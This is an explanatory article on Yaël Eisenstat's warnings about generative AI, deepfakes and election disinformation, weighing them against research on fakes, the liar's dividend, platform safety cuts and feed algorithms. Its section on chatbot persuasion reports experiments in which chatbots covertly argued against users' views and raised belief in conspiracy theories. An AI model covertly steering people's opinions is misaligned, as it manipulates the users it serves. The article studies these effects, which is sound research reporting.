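# Yaël Eisenstat on generative AI, elections and disinformation

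## Who Yaël Eisenstat is and what they said about AI and elections

Yaël Eisenstat is an American technology policy specialist and former intelligence officer who ran elections integrity operations for political advertising at Facebook in 2018, left after six months and became a prominent critic of the company. In 2023 and 2024, when chatbots and image generators were newly popular and a US presidential election was approaching, Eisenstat began to focus on generative AI. Eisenstat argued that it endangers elections mainly by eroding trust, because people who know that convincing fakes exist may stop believing anything, even true reports. Eisenstat also argued that social media companies add to the danger because their products spread whatever holds attention and they have laid off many of the employees who dealt with abuse.

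Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive people, and it is usually called misinformation when people pass it on without that intent.

A recommendation algorithm is an older form of AI that chooses what each user of a platform sees next, often by predicting what will hold that user's attention. Eisenstat's warnings about AI as a threat to democracy often refer to this ranking software at Facebook or YouTube rather than to image generators. Trust and safety teams write and enforce technology companies' rules against abuse, deception and violence. Meta, Twitter and other large companies laid off thousands of trust and safety employees in 2022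 and 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Reduce the Danger of Social Media Facilitating Political Intimidation*.

### From counter-extremism to Facebook

Eisenstat spent thirteen years in the US government as an intelligence officer, a diplomat and a White House adviser. Much of the work concerned extremism in East Africa. In DWT's *Project W* (2023), an interview published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's program for startup founders, Eisenstat described trying to understand what makes certain people susceptible to extremist messages and when it becomes too late to reach them. Around 2015, Eisenstat began to see similar patterns in the United States and concluded that the online world contributed to them, perhaps along with other causes. When Eisenstat first applied the word "radicalizing" to Americans, others dismissed it as ridiculously extreme.

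In *These Disinformation Trends Worry Expert Yaël Eisenstat* (2024), an interview with the free-expression organization PEN America, Eisenstat explained how radicalization moved from extremist recruiters to social media. As life moved online, the old tactics became easier to use at scale and no longer needed a human contact. Eisenstat's broad definition of radicalization includes both people who act on extreme views in anti-democratic ways and people who refuse to see anyone with an opposing view as worth engaging with. By that definition, radicalization can seriously damage a society even if nobody changes their vote, which helps explain why Eisenstat later worried about fakes that persuade nobody.

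Eisenstat told PEN America that Facebook made the job offer in 2018, one minute after Mark Zuckerberg left a Senate hearing where he had repeatedly promised to take election integrity more seriously. The job covered political advertising, not elections on the platform as a whole, though shorter versions of the job title leave out that limit. Eisenstat had already criticized the company in public and took the job cautiously. Eisenstat then disagreed with Facebook over business and design decisions, such as its exemption of political figures from rules that applied to everyone else and senior managers' refusal to approve a plan to screen political ads for false voting information. Eisenstat left in November 2018 and spent the following years speaking and writing about what had gone wrong, most visibly in a 2020 TED talk.

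From September 2022 to January 2024, Eisenstat headed the Center for Technology and Society at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism and other hate. Eisenstat then joined Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and now called the Cybersafety Research Center. JNS's *ADL vice president resigns after three others who left tech team* quotes Eisenstat's LinkedIn explanation for the move, which began "With the U.S. election fast approaching". In 2026 Eisenstat became chief executive of the NGO Information Sharing and Analysis Center (NGO-ISAC), which announced a starting date of November 4. More than 500 US nonprofits belong to it and warn one another of digital attacks, according to NGO-ISAC's *No one should have to defend civil society alone*. All the 2023 texts come from the ADL period, and the main 2024 texts come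 from the first months at Cybersecurity for Democracy.

### The texts of 2023

The interview with DWT, published on May 4, 2023, was for founders of technology companies and mostly concerned social media. Eisenstat's main point was that platforms treat advertisers as their customers, so they build algorithms to keep users scrolling for as long as possible, and that companies with this incentive will not regulate themselves. Eisenstat did not accuse anyone of setting out to make people angry. Strong positive emotion also keeps people scrolling, while material that stirs no strong emotion does not.

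Near the end, the conversation turned to the wider argument about AI. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Eisenstat objected to who got the credit for raising the alarm. Women and people of color had done so first, Eisenstat said, naming Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and Safiya Noble, a scholar known for work on bias in search engines. Eisenstat said of these early critics that "their voices get co-opted" once more powerful people take up the cause. Eisenstat's explanation for why they spoke up first was that the people a product harms most tend to notice the harm early.

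The remark places Eisenstat nearer to researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination and harassment, than to those who study the loss of control over future systems, but it supports no broader conclusion. Eisenstat did not say whether a pause was a good idea or whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Someone can warn early about biased search results and still disagree with a letter about much more powerful systems, but Eisenstat treated the two as a single movement without arguing for it.

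Six weeks later, *Breaking Open Tech's Black Box* (Eisenstat, 2023) urged Congress to pass a federal transparency law for large platforms. Eisenstat drew on experience at Facebook. After leaving, Eisenstat had said publicly that the company's leaders refused to take necessary steps against voter suppression in the 2018 midterms, but at the time it was "my word against theirs". In Eisenstat's view, the internal documents that whistleblower Frances Haugen later released changed this by giving outsiders evidence of how the company's own products spread divisive content. The essay mentioned generative AI only briefly, as another kind of system about which lawmakers should demand information, and did not yet connect it to elections.

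Eisenstat addressed generative AI and elections on November 3, 2023, in a statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings on AI policy that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. *Written Statement U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) describes a "perfect storm" of algorithms that amplify incendiary content, generative tools that anyone can use, and depleted trust and safety teams. Eisenstat conceded that manipulated content in elections was not new, but argued that access and volume had changed. Anyone with basic technical skills and an internet connection could now produce highly convincing fake images, video and audio and send them around the world at little or no cost, and the platforms' algorithms would then promote whatever drew a reaction, accurate or not.

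Eisenstat organized the body of the statement as five considerations for lawmakers and companies. The first was that AI can help companies moderate content, but not if they care only about methods that work at global scale. The second was that online platforms fed offline violence before generative AI reached the mass market, with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 as the main example. The third and fourth were that the new tools are easy to use and that extremists already use them. The fifth was that merely knowing about such tools can lead people to doubt genuine material. The opening paragraphs did mention that democratic institutions rely on trust, but most of what the senators read about generative AI concerned people making and spreading fakes.

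Eisenstat wrote this statement as a vice president of the ADL, and it partly represents the organization's position. The recommendations are made in the ADL's name ("ADL urges government to regulate AI"), and one section argues that antisemitism and election disinformation are inextricably linked. Several of the examples come from the ADL's field. In one, supporters of a white supremacist network created a deepfake in which the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz appeared to make antisemitic claims.

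Some of the evidence for the link is thin. Eisenstat noted that nearly one in five Americans believes QAnon conspiracy theories and that the same share accepts six or more antisemitic tropes, but equal percentages do not show that the same people hold both sets of beliefs. Eisenstat wrote the passages about Facebook in the first person, from experience, and had been making the same points for years before joining the ADL. Readers who want Eisenstat's own view can give more weight to those passages and to whatever recurs in the texts after January 2024.

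### The change of emphasis in 2024

Eisenstat spoke on AI and elections several times in the spring of 2024. At *Societal Implications of AI* (2024), a session of a Council on Foreign Relations workshop for college teachers on March 14 and 15, Eisenstat covered the implications for democracies, while other speakers covered geopolitics and the future of work. In April Eisenstat gave a talk on polarization, elections and AI at the Munich Dialogues on Democracy. The John Adams Institute's *Yaël Eisenstat*, an announcement of a talk on the same theme, noted that more than half the world's population would go to the polls that year.

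Eisenstat's op-eds from this period focused more on social media. *Hate is surging online*, published in The Hill, was about hate on the platforms and what Congress could do about it. In January 2024, Eisenstat and Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, wrote about the failure of old legislation to deal with violence that technology helps to fuel.

Eisenstat made the trust argument most clearly in a PEN America interview of April 4, 2024. PEN America works with journalists, and Eisenstat advised its disinformation programs. Asked which trends were most worrying, Eisenstat first named recommendation algorithms, a concern for many years, and then discussed newer tools. Eisenstat's greatest worry about these was that "the mere awareness that these tools exist" might lead people to stop trusting any information, however reliable, and "not necessarily" that deepfakes would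 persuade millions of people to vote one way or the other, or drive large numbers to violence. Eisenstat expected that citizens would then become resigned or disgusted and stop trying to deal with serious problems.

So the point that came fifth in November had moved to the front by April. But Eisenstat said "not necessarily", which allows that some fakes may change votes, and called the loss of trust "one of my bigger concerns", not the only one. The audience may also explain part of the difference. Senators can pass laws against deceptive uses of a tool, whereas reporters have to decide how to tell readers that a recording is unverified without teaching them to doubt everything. Eisenstat admitted having no perfect answer to that problem.

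In May, Eisenstat's emphasis shifted again, away from generative AI. She wrote *Tech Platforms Must Do More to Avoid Contributing to Potential Political Violence* (2024) for Just Security with Justin Hendrix, the editor of the online publication Tech Policy Press, and Daniel Kreiss, a political communication scholar at the University of North Carolina. The article, about the risk of violence around the November election, cited a Brennan Center survey in which 38% of election officials reported violent threats. It also criticized platforms for loosening their rules on false claims of electoral fraud.

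AI came up only in the closing paragraph, where the three authors wrote that "so much of the conversation about tech accountability has moved on" to deceptive uses of AI. They noted that AI-made content still reached the public largely through the platforms on which the "Stop the Steal" campaign had spread in 2020. A lawmaker or journalist who thinks only about how people make fakes may overlook the companies that distribute them.

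The article accompanied *Preventing Tech-Fueled Political Violence*, a longer report by Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss (2024) that came out of a meeting of experts on March 26. The report's seven recommendations all address online platforms, not the developers of generative AI. This fits their view that distribution is the neglected part of the problem, although the meeting was about platforms and violence from the start.

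Eisenstat's view probably changed less in these months than the three texts suggest when read in a row. All its parts were already in the Senate statement, and Eisenstat told PEN America that "My concerns have been similar for years". The worry about volume also remained. The Lavin Agency, a speakers' bureau, quotes Eisenstat on AI-generated content "flooding people's feeds" on a page that dates from Eisenstat's time at Cybersecurity for Democracy. Mostly the order of the parts changed, which matters for policy because someone who fears convincing fakes above all will look first to the companies that build the tools, while someone who fears amplification will look to Meta, X and YouTube.

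Eisenstat's emphasis has not changed since May 2024. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026), in *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*, again wrote that public conversation had moved from social media to AI and that platforms remained the "megaphones" through which political leaders and other influencers reach the public. By then they listed AI-generated deception alongside incitement, harassment and foreign interference among the issues that platforms' election policies should cover.

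## How fake media could harm an election: deception and lost trust

The "perfect storm" in Eisenstat's *Written Statement* (2023) combined an old problem, algorithms that amplify content, with two recent ones, cuts to safety teams and cheap generative tools. Eisenstat was right that the tools were easy to use. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a voice like Joe Biden's told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero's *'Not the AI election'* (2024), a review of the US campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The ease of making such fakes doesn't show how much they harm an election, and people who warn about them often mean different harms.

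### Deception, denial and distrust

The most obvious harm is deception, in which voters believe a fake and change their vote or stay home because of it. Voters' knowledge that AI can imitate anyone can also help a politician dismiss genuine evidence as fake and perhaps escape blame, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Finally, people may stop trusting recordings and reports, whoever they come from. Any of these harms can happen without the others. A fake that fools nobody may still add to general doubt, and a politician may escape blame by calling evidence fake even if voters trust the news as much as before.

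Two of the fakes in Eisenstat's statement may have deceived viewers. In February 2023, a viral video appeared to show President Biden announcing a military draft for the war in Ukraine. About 45 seconds in, the far-right activist Jack Posobiec told viewers that his producers had made it to illustrate his prediction for the country. Anyone who stopped watching early could have missed this, and the fact-checking site Snopes thought the video misleading enough to debunk. In October 2023, an AI-made video on X showed Jill Biden denouncing her husband's support for Israel. Others quickly identified it as a deepfake. Eisenstat's evidence of harm was that people kept discussing it, but this does not show that they believed it.

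The New Hampshire robocall was a clearer attempt to deceive. It targeted turnout, so it could have done damage without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a real crowd of Kamala Harris supporters was AI-made, trying to use the existence of fakes to discredit true evidence. The claim fits the liar's dividend only loosely, because the pictures showed a rival's popularity rather than misconduct by Trump. Tuquero also described two cases that fit better. Trump had falsely said that AI produced a montage of his own gaffes, and Mark Robinson, then lieutenant governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. These cases show that politicians try the tactic, but they do not show that it gains them support from voters.

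Eisenstat's example of the liar's dividend fits the term poorly. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, unverified reports spread that babies and toddlers had been decapitated in the kibbutz Kfar Aza. President Biden referred to the reports in a national address, but the Israeli government and the US State Department could not immediately confirm that pictures were authentic, and accusations of propaganda followed on social media. The Israeli prime minister's office posted graphic photographs that several sources later verified. Eisenstat wrote that mistrust had taken hold by then.

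In the strict sense, a liar's dividend requires someone who gains by dismissing true evidence as fake, and Eisenstat named no such person. Much of the doubt also arose simply because a president had repeated a report before anyone had confirmed it. Verified photographs establish only what they show, not every earlier report about the attack. The episode is better evidence of lost trust, though AI is only one possible cause of that loss.

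The mismatch arises because Eisenstat used the term in the Senate statement for any case in which people question genuine content because they know about synthetic media. Five months later, in the interview with PEN America, Eisenstat gave an example that fits exactly, in which a candidate caught on a recording saying something horrible only has to say that it is fake.

### What fakes did in the 2024 elections

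Eisenstat told the senators that AI-generated content would "undoubtedly be prevalent" throughout the 2024 election season. It was probably more common than in any earlier election, but it made up a small share of the false material that researchers and fact-checkers found. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected counts from several countries. In India, a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9% of the content that professional fact-checkers examined. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the examples of election misinformation it had tracked.

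The most quoted figure comes from Meta, which reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. Meta has an interest in a low number, and the count leaves out any fakes that fact-checkers did not select or recognize. But the other counts, which do not come from Meta, also found few AI fakes, so they probably were rare.

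These figures measure how common fakes were, not how many votes they changed, and a single well-timed fake would barely affect them. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio clip that suggested the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment explain the result better than the clip does. That is plausible, but it does not show that the clip had no effect. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the 2024 elections, but not subtle ones.

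They argue that the effect is small because false content was already easy to make, and the harder task is reaching voters, who have little attention to spare. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to look for it because it supports what they already think, and a crude fake or a plain lie is enough for them. Examples from the United States in 2024 support this. Tuquero reported that a Russian network spread a video of a woman claiming that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, and that its makers had used an actor, not AI. Trump's false claims about noncitizens voting needed no fabricated footage.

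One reason not to be too reassured is that precautions may have kept the numbers down. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, and Daniel Schiff, a technology policy scholar at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that safeguards, state laws and public attention had all mattered. If so, warnings like Eisenstat's helped prevent some of the predicted harm, and a quiet year is weaker evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

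A fake can also do damage even when viewers find it hard to believe. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake of a politician scored low on credibility but still left viewers with a false impression and a worse opinion of the politician. Much political AI content in 2024 was openly exaggerated. After Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, AI images on the theme spread widely online. Few people probably mistook these memes for photographs, but Schiff thought that deepfakes did seem to stir up partisan hostility. This is close to the harm in Eisenstat's broad definition of radicalization, in which people come to see their opponents as not worth engaging with.

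It is less clear whether AI makes this worse than older methods would. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from fall 2020 with 5,724 respondents. In those experiments, deepfake videos turned people against their target about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack ads did.

That finding concerns the deepfakes of 2020, and fakes have become much harder to spot. By April 2026, as the midterms approached, more than two dozen states had passed laws on deepfaked political content, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). A large number of fakes would confirm Eisenstat's prediction about volume, but it would not show that voters believed them.

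### Persuasion by chatbot

Most of the striking recent evidence on AI and political opinion comes from experiments in which people knowingly talk with a chatbot, not from studies of fakes. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model, and the conversations raised their belief.

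Covert persuasion by chatbots looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted them by 21.

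Simon and Altay were skeptical partly because political campaigns usually persuade people very little. They cited a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero. The chatbot results weaken that argument, at least for people willing to sit through a conversation. They leave the argument about fakes largely unchanged, because a chatbot persuades by giving reasons and answering objections, which a forged video cannot do. Changing someone's opinion about one policy also doesn't necessarily change their vote. The experiments suggest a danger that Eisenstat's 2023 statement, which was about fabricated media and the algorithms that spread it, did not describe.

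### Do politicians gain by crying fake?

The main evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants watched a video clip, or read a transcript, of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something embarrassing or insensitive. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response falsely claiming that the story was misinformation or a deepfake. In one version of this response, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other, the politician accused opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

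Among people who had read about the scandal, the politician's claim that the story was fake raised support by 0.17 standard deviations when it appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it attacked opponents. Political psychologists would regard these as small to medium effects. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. The tactic even won over some supporters of the other party.

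The false claims mostly failed when people had watched the scandal on video. Three of the four comparisons found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, from November 2022, attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers could not tell why. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% in early 2021 to 8%, but the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger than usual. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers suggested that growing awareness of deepfakes might make such false claims more effective.

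A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video, though with a different comparison. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated one politician's leadership at 4.39 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other's at 4.07 and 3.01. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated.

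The two studies are compatible. An apology admits the offense, so part of the gap that Grohmann and colleagues found may reflect harm from the apology rather than a benefit from lying. Their study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, the comparison Schiff and colleagues used for video. Its participants were also mostly students who did not know the politicians and could not vote for them. It shows that a false claim can make people doubt real footage, but not how many American voters would forgive a candidate they already know.

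It is also uncertain how much of the liar's dividend depends on AI. In one of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention fakes. Claiming misinformation beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This result is consistent with plain denials, which politicians used long before deepfakes existed, working about as well as claims of misinformation. But voters' awareness of fakes may have made plain denials more believable, which the experiment could not test.

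Eisenstat's hypothetical candidate was caught on an audio recording, a form of evidence that neither study tested separately. She told PEN America that it would not matter whether journalists proved the recording authentic, since the doubt would already be there. This seems too pessimistic, because Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain. In a real campaign, though, the fact-check has to reach the people who heard the denial.

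### Lost trust and the effect of warnings

Eisenstat's greatest worry about the new tools was that awareness of fakes would lead people to distrust everything. There is less evidence for this than for the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to lower trust in the media, but the claims had no significant effect compared with silence. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect either, although the participants who most suspected manipulation also trusted the media least. Participants in both studies saw a single claim about a single scandal, so neither study can show what years of such claims would do. Trust was also low to begin with. Between 23% and 33% of the Americans who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

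Simon and Altay found little sign of general doubt outside experiments. They expect people to rely more on sources they already trust, not to give up on all sources. People may instead doubt selectively. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), about the conflict in Sudan, describes people who reject correct but unwelcome information on the grounds that it might be a deepfake. Selective doubt could harm an election as badly as general distrust would, because each side would keep its own version of events.

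There is stronger evidence that warnings about deepfakes make people doubt genuine videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments in 2020. In the first, about 1,400 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. In the second, 1,925 people watched real footage from 2002 of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. In both experiments, half the participants saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

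The warning did not help viewers tell real videos from fake ones. Among people who watched the deepfake, it raised the share who thought the video was fake from 24% to 35%, but it also made people who watched real videos more suspicious. Ternovski and colleagues concluded that politicians could use true statements about deepfakes to disown their own words.

If mere awareness of the tools does the damage, then Eisenstat adds to it by telling senators and reporters about them. Simon and Altay similarly object that alarm about AI in general could lead voters to doubt a fair result. They also concede that the alarm may have done some good and that overreacting may do less harm than underreacting.

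Eisenstat worried that reporters' caveats about unverified recordings would also spread distrust. But reporters cannot simply drop the caveats, because candidates and official sources may release altered material themselves, as she pointed out.

Specific instruction seems to work better than general alarm. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. One described common errors in AI-generated images, and another let people practice and told them when they were wrong. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize fake images by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real ones. Earlier attempts to teach similar skills had made people worse at recognizing real images, so the details of the lesson matter. Lessons that rely on visible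 errors may lose their value as image generators improve.

Warnings about chatbots involve a similar trade-off. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people strongly warned about a model's political bias found it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, but their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10. Some loss of trust may be appropriate, since chatbots make mistakes, including about voting.

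None of these experiments tested the kind of caveat Eisenstat had in mind, which concerns one recording and not deepfakes in general. But a sentence about what AI can now do is similar to the warning that made people doubt real videos. Reporters would probably be safer saying what is unconfirmed about the particular recording and who is checking it, then reporting the result as prominently as the doubt.

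## Whether AI companies are repeating social media's mistakes

Part of Eisenstat's case for regulating AI is an analogy with social media. Lawmakers left social media companies to regulate themselves, the companies did it badly, and Eisenstat does not want AI to go the same way. No single text contains the whole argument, but the texts of 2023 and 2024 together suggest these steps:

1. Companies that sell attention to advertisers build products that hold attention.
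2. Safety work usually loses out when it slows growth.
3. These companies therefore will not regulate themselves well enough.
4. AI developers face similar pressures.
5. Lawmakers who wait for AI to do harm before regulating it will therefore repeat the mistake they made with social media.

Eisenstat rejected self-regulation in an interview with DWT and said that investors press founders to put growth ahead of everything else. Eisenstat concluded in a Senate statement that "we cannot afford to wait until further harms occur" before reining in big tech.

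Eisenstat gives little explanation of why AI developers would repeat social media companies' mistakes. She told the senators that technology companies lack sufficient incentive to put public trust and safety first, and that lawmakers should examine AI companies' business models. But in her statement she does not describe them, or explain why a company that sells chatbot subscriptions would neglect safety for the same reasons as one that sells advertising.

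Eisenstat's advice to founders, described in the DWT interview, is a better link between social media and AI companies than advertising is. Before joining the ADL, Eisenstat advised very young companies at Betalab, an initiative of the startup investor Betaworks. Eisenstat recalled telling one founder about five things that could go terribly wrong with his product. He replied that he was a good person, so his product would be good. According to Eisenstat, all five problems have since appeared in the founder's field. Other founders said they could not yet afford safety staff. Eisenstat answered that fixing a problem after release is much harder than building in some protection at the start.

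Investors can pressure any company that depends on their money, and AI laboratories need a great deal of it. Still, this is one anecdote about an unnamed company, and investors may also worry about the scandals and lawsuits that an unsafe product could bring.

### Facebook's refusal to screen political ads

Eisenstat's best evidence about how safety work loses out comes from Facebook. In 2018, Eisenstat's team drew up a plan to use AI systems to scan political ads and keep out false information about voting before the US midterm elections. The plan covered only what Eisenstat called the most fundamental and indisputable election information, so Facebook would not have had to judge whether a candidate was lying about taxes or immigration. Eisenstat considered the plan entirely achievable, but senior managers refused to approve it, partly because it did not "scale globally".

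Eisenstat has a strong reply to this objection. Countries and even individual states have their own voting rules, so no single system can check voting information everywhere. A company that insists on a global solution will end up with none. A manager could fairly answer that engineers' time is limited and that a tool for one country helps only that country's users. But Facebook was selling political ads there a few months before an election with a known date.

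The story supports the claim that a growing company prefers whatever works at scale, which is a different problem from the one advertising creates. It does not show that the managers feared losing users' attention or advertisers' money. It is also Eisenstat's own account, and the statement does not give the managers' other reasons.

Facebook and its competitors did more in 2020. Eisenstat told PEN America that many platforms had election integrity policies by then and seemed to give the work some priority before election day, although they still let "Stop the Steal" spread. So companies sometimes invest in safety even when no law requires it. In 2024, Eisenstat complained that the platforms had since gone backwards.

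### How deeply companies cut their safety teams

The most widely quoted figure on the layoffs comes from the American advocacy group Free Press (2023), which counted more than 40,000 employees and contractors laid off by Meta, Twitter and YouTube. The number, which is often misread, covers all jobs, and Free Press said only that "many" of the losses were on trust and safety teams. Meta's share of about 21,000 is also a company-wide total, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*.

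Counts of safety jobs alone are much smaller. The Counter Extremism Project's *Big Tech Companies Cut Ethics And Safety Staff Following Section 230 Ruling* lists several cuts. (Section 230 is the US law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts.) Twitter laid off 15% of its trust and safety staff. Meta eliminated 200 content moderation positions and at least 100 similar ones at Instagram. Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut a third of the staff who identified misinformation and radicalization. These counts are partial, so they give only a minimum for the cuts.

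Meta disputed the idea that it had abandoned the work. In December 2023, an Associated Press story in Fortune quoted Meta's website as saying that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that no technology company invested more in protecting elections online. This figure is as broad as the one from Free Press, which was also 40,000. It does not show how many of those people worked on elections, or whether more had done so a year earlier.

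A New York Times article of February 2023 described a general retreat from fighting disinformation. In *One Click Deeper*, Katie Harbath (2023), who worked on elections at Facebook for years, accused the newspaper of drawing "a simple conclusion from a subset of data" and pointed out that people were still working on these problems, even at Twitter. But she was also worried about the layoffs, because so many countries would vote in 2024.

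Changes to rules and features are easier to verify than staff numbers. Free Press found that the three companies had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, disabled the feature that let American users report election disinformation, according to the Shorenstein Center. In June 2023, YouTube announced that it would stop removing false claims of widespread fraud in past US elections, though it would still act on content that misled people about current ones. The company said it wanted to protect open debate, Fortune reported.

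Meta retreated further in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and left ordinary users to correct falsehoods. In 2023 it had boasted of having the largest independent fact-checking network of any platform. In a survey of about 7,000 active users, covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rise in 'Harmful Content' Since Meta Policy Rollbacks, Survey Shows*, respondents reported more harmful content since the change. This is weaker evidence than a count of posts, since people who had read about the new rules may have been looking for such content.

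In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), technology journalist Casey Newton described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. But workers told Newton that their jobs had mostly stayed the same. New laws had forced their companies to pay attention to child safety, so they were building systems to check users' ages and detect grooming.

All this supports Eisenstat's claim that voluntary safety work is fragile. It gives less support to the explanation that companies cut the work because it slowed growth. Newton put much of the blame on political pressure from American conservatives and on Elon Musk's example at X. An essay on trust and safety in Tech Policy Press cited a slump in technology stocks after the pandemic. The child safety work is the best evidence for Eisenstat's remedy, because companies kept doing the work the law required while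 dropping voluntary work.

Newton also saw a drawback in the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The law helped turn an idealistic profession into one that checks boxes for lawyers. Companies could relax in the United States, where legal requirements were weaker.

### Whether feeds amplify divisive and false content

Eisenstat told the senators it was "widely recognized" that social media algorithms amplify incendiary content more than truthful content, but the evidence is more mixed. A ranking algorithm could promote hostile posts without promoting false ones, and it could promote either without changing anyone's political views.

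The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, as Eisenstat's account of the business model would predict. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more material from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what Eisenstat's claim implies. Their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not change measurably.

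*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) found that users in the experiment's comparison group saw less misinformation than they normally would have, because Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore cannot show that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from falsehoods. The emergency changes support Eisenstat's case, since they show that Meta could reduce misinformation when it chose to.

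A broader limitation is that the experiment changed individual users' feeds while everyone around them kept the usual ranking. If politicians and news outlets write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks angry posts higher, people with a chronological feed will see those posts too.

Newer experiments on Twitter and X found clearer effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected with the newest posts from the accounts people followed. The algorithm favored angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

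Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether hostile political posts change how people feel about the opposing party. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that moved these posts up or down in their feeds. After ten days, this had shifted their feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was small, but the experiment was short and left most of the feed unchanged.

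A 2023 experiment may explain why turning off an algorithm sometimes seems to have no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. The feed had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

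These experiments support Eisenstat's claim more strongly for hostile content than for false content, and more strongly for X than for Facebook. None of them measured how far algorithms spread AI-made fakes.

### Chatbots as a source of voting information

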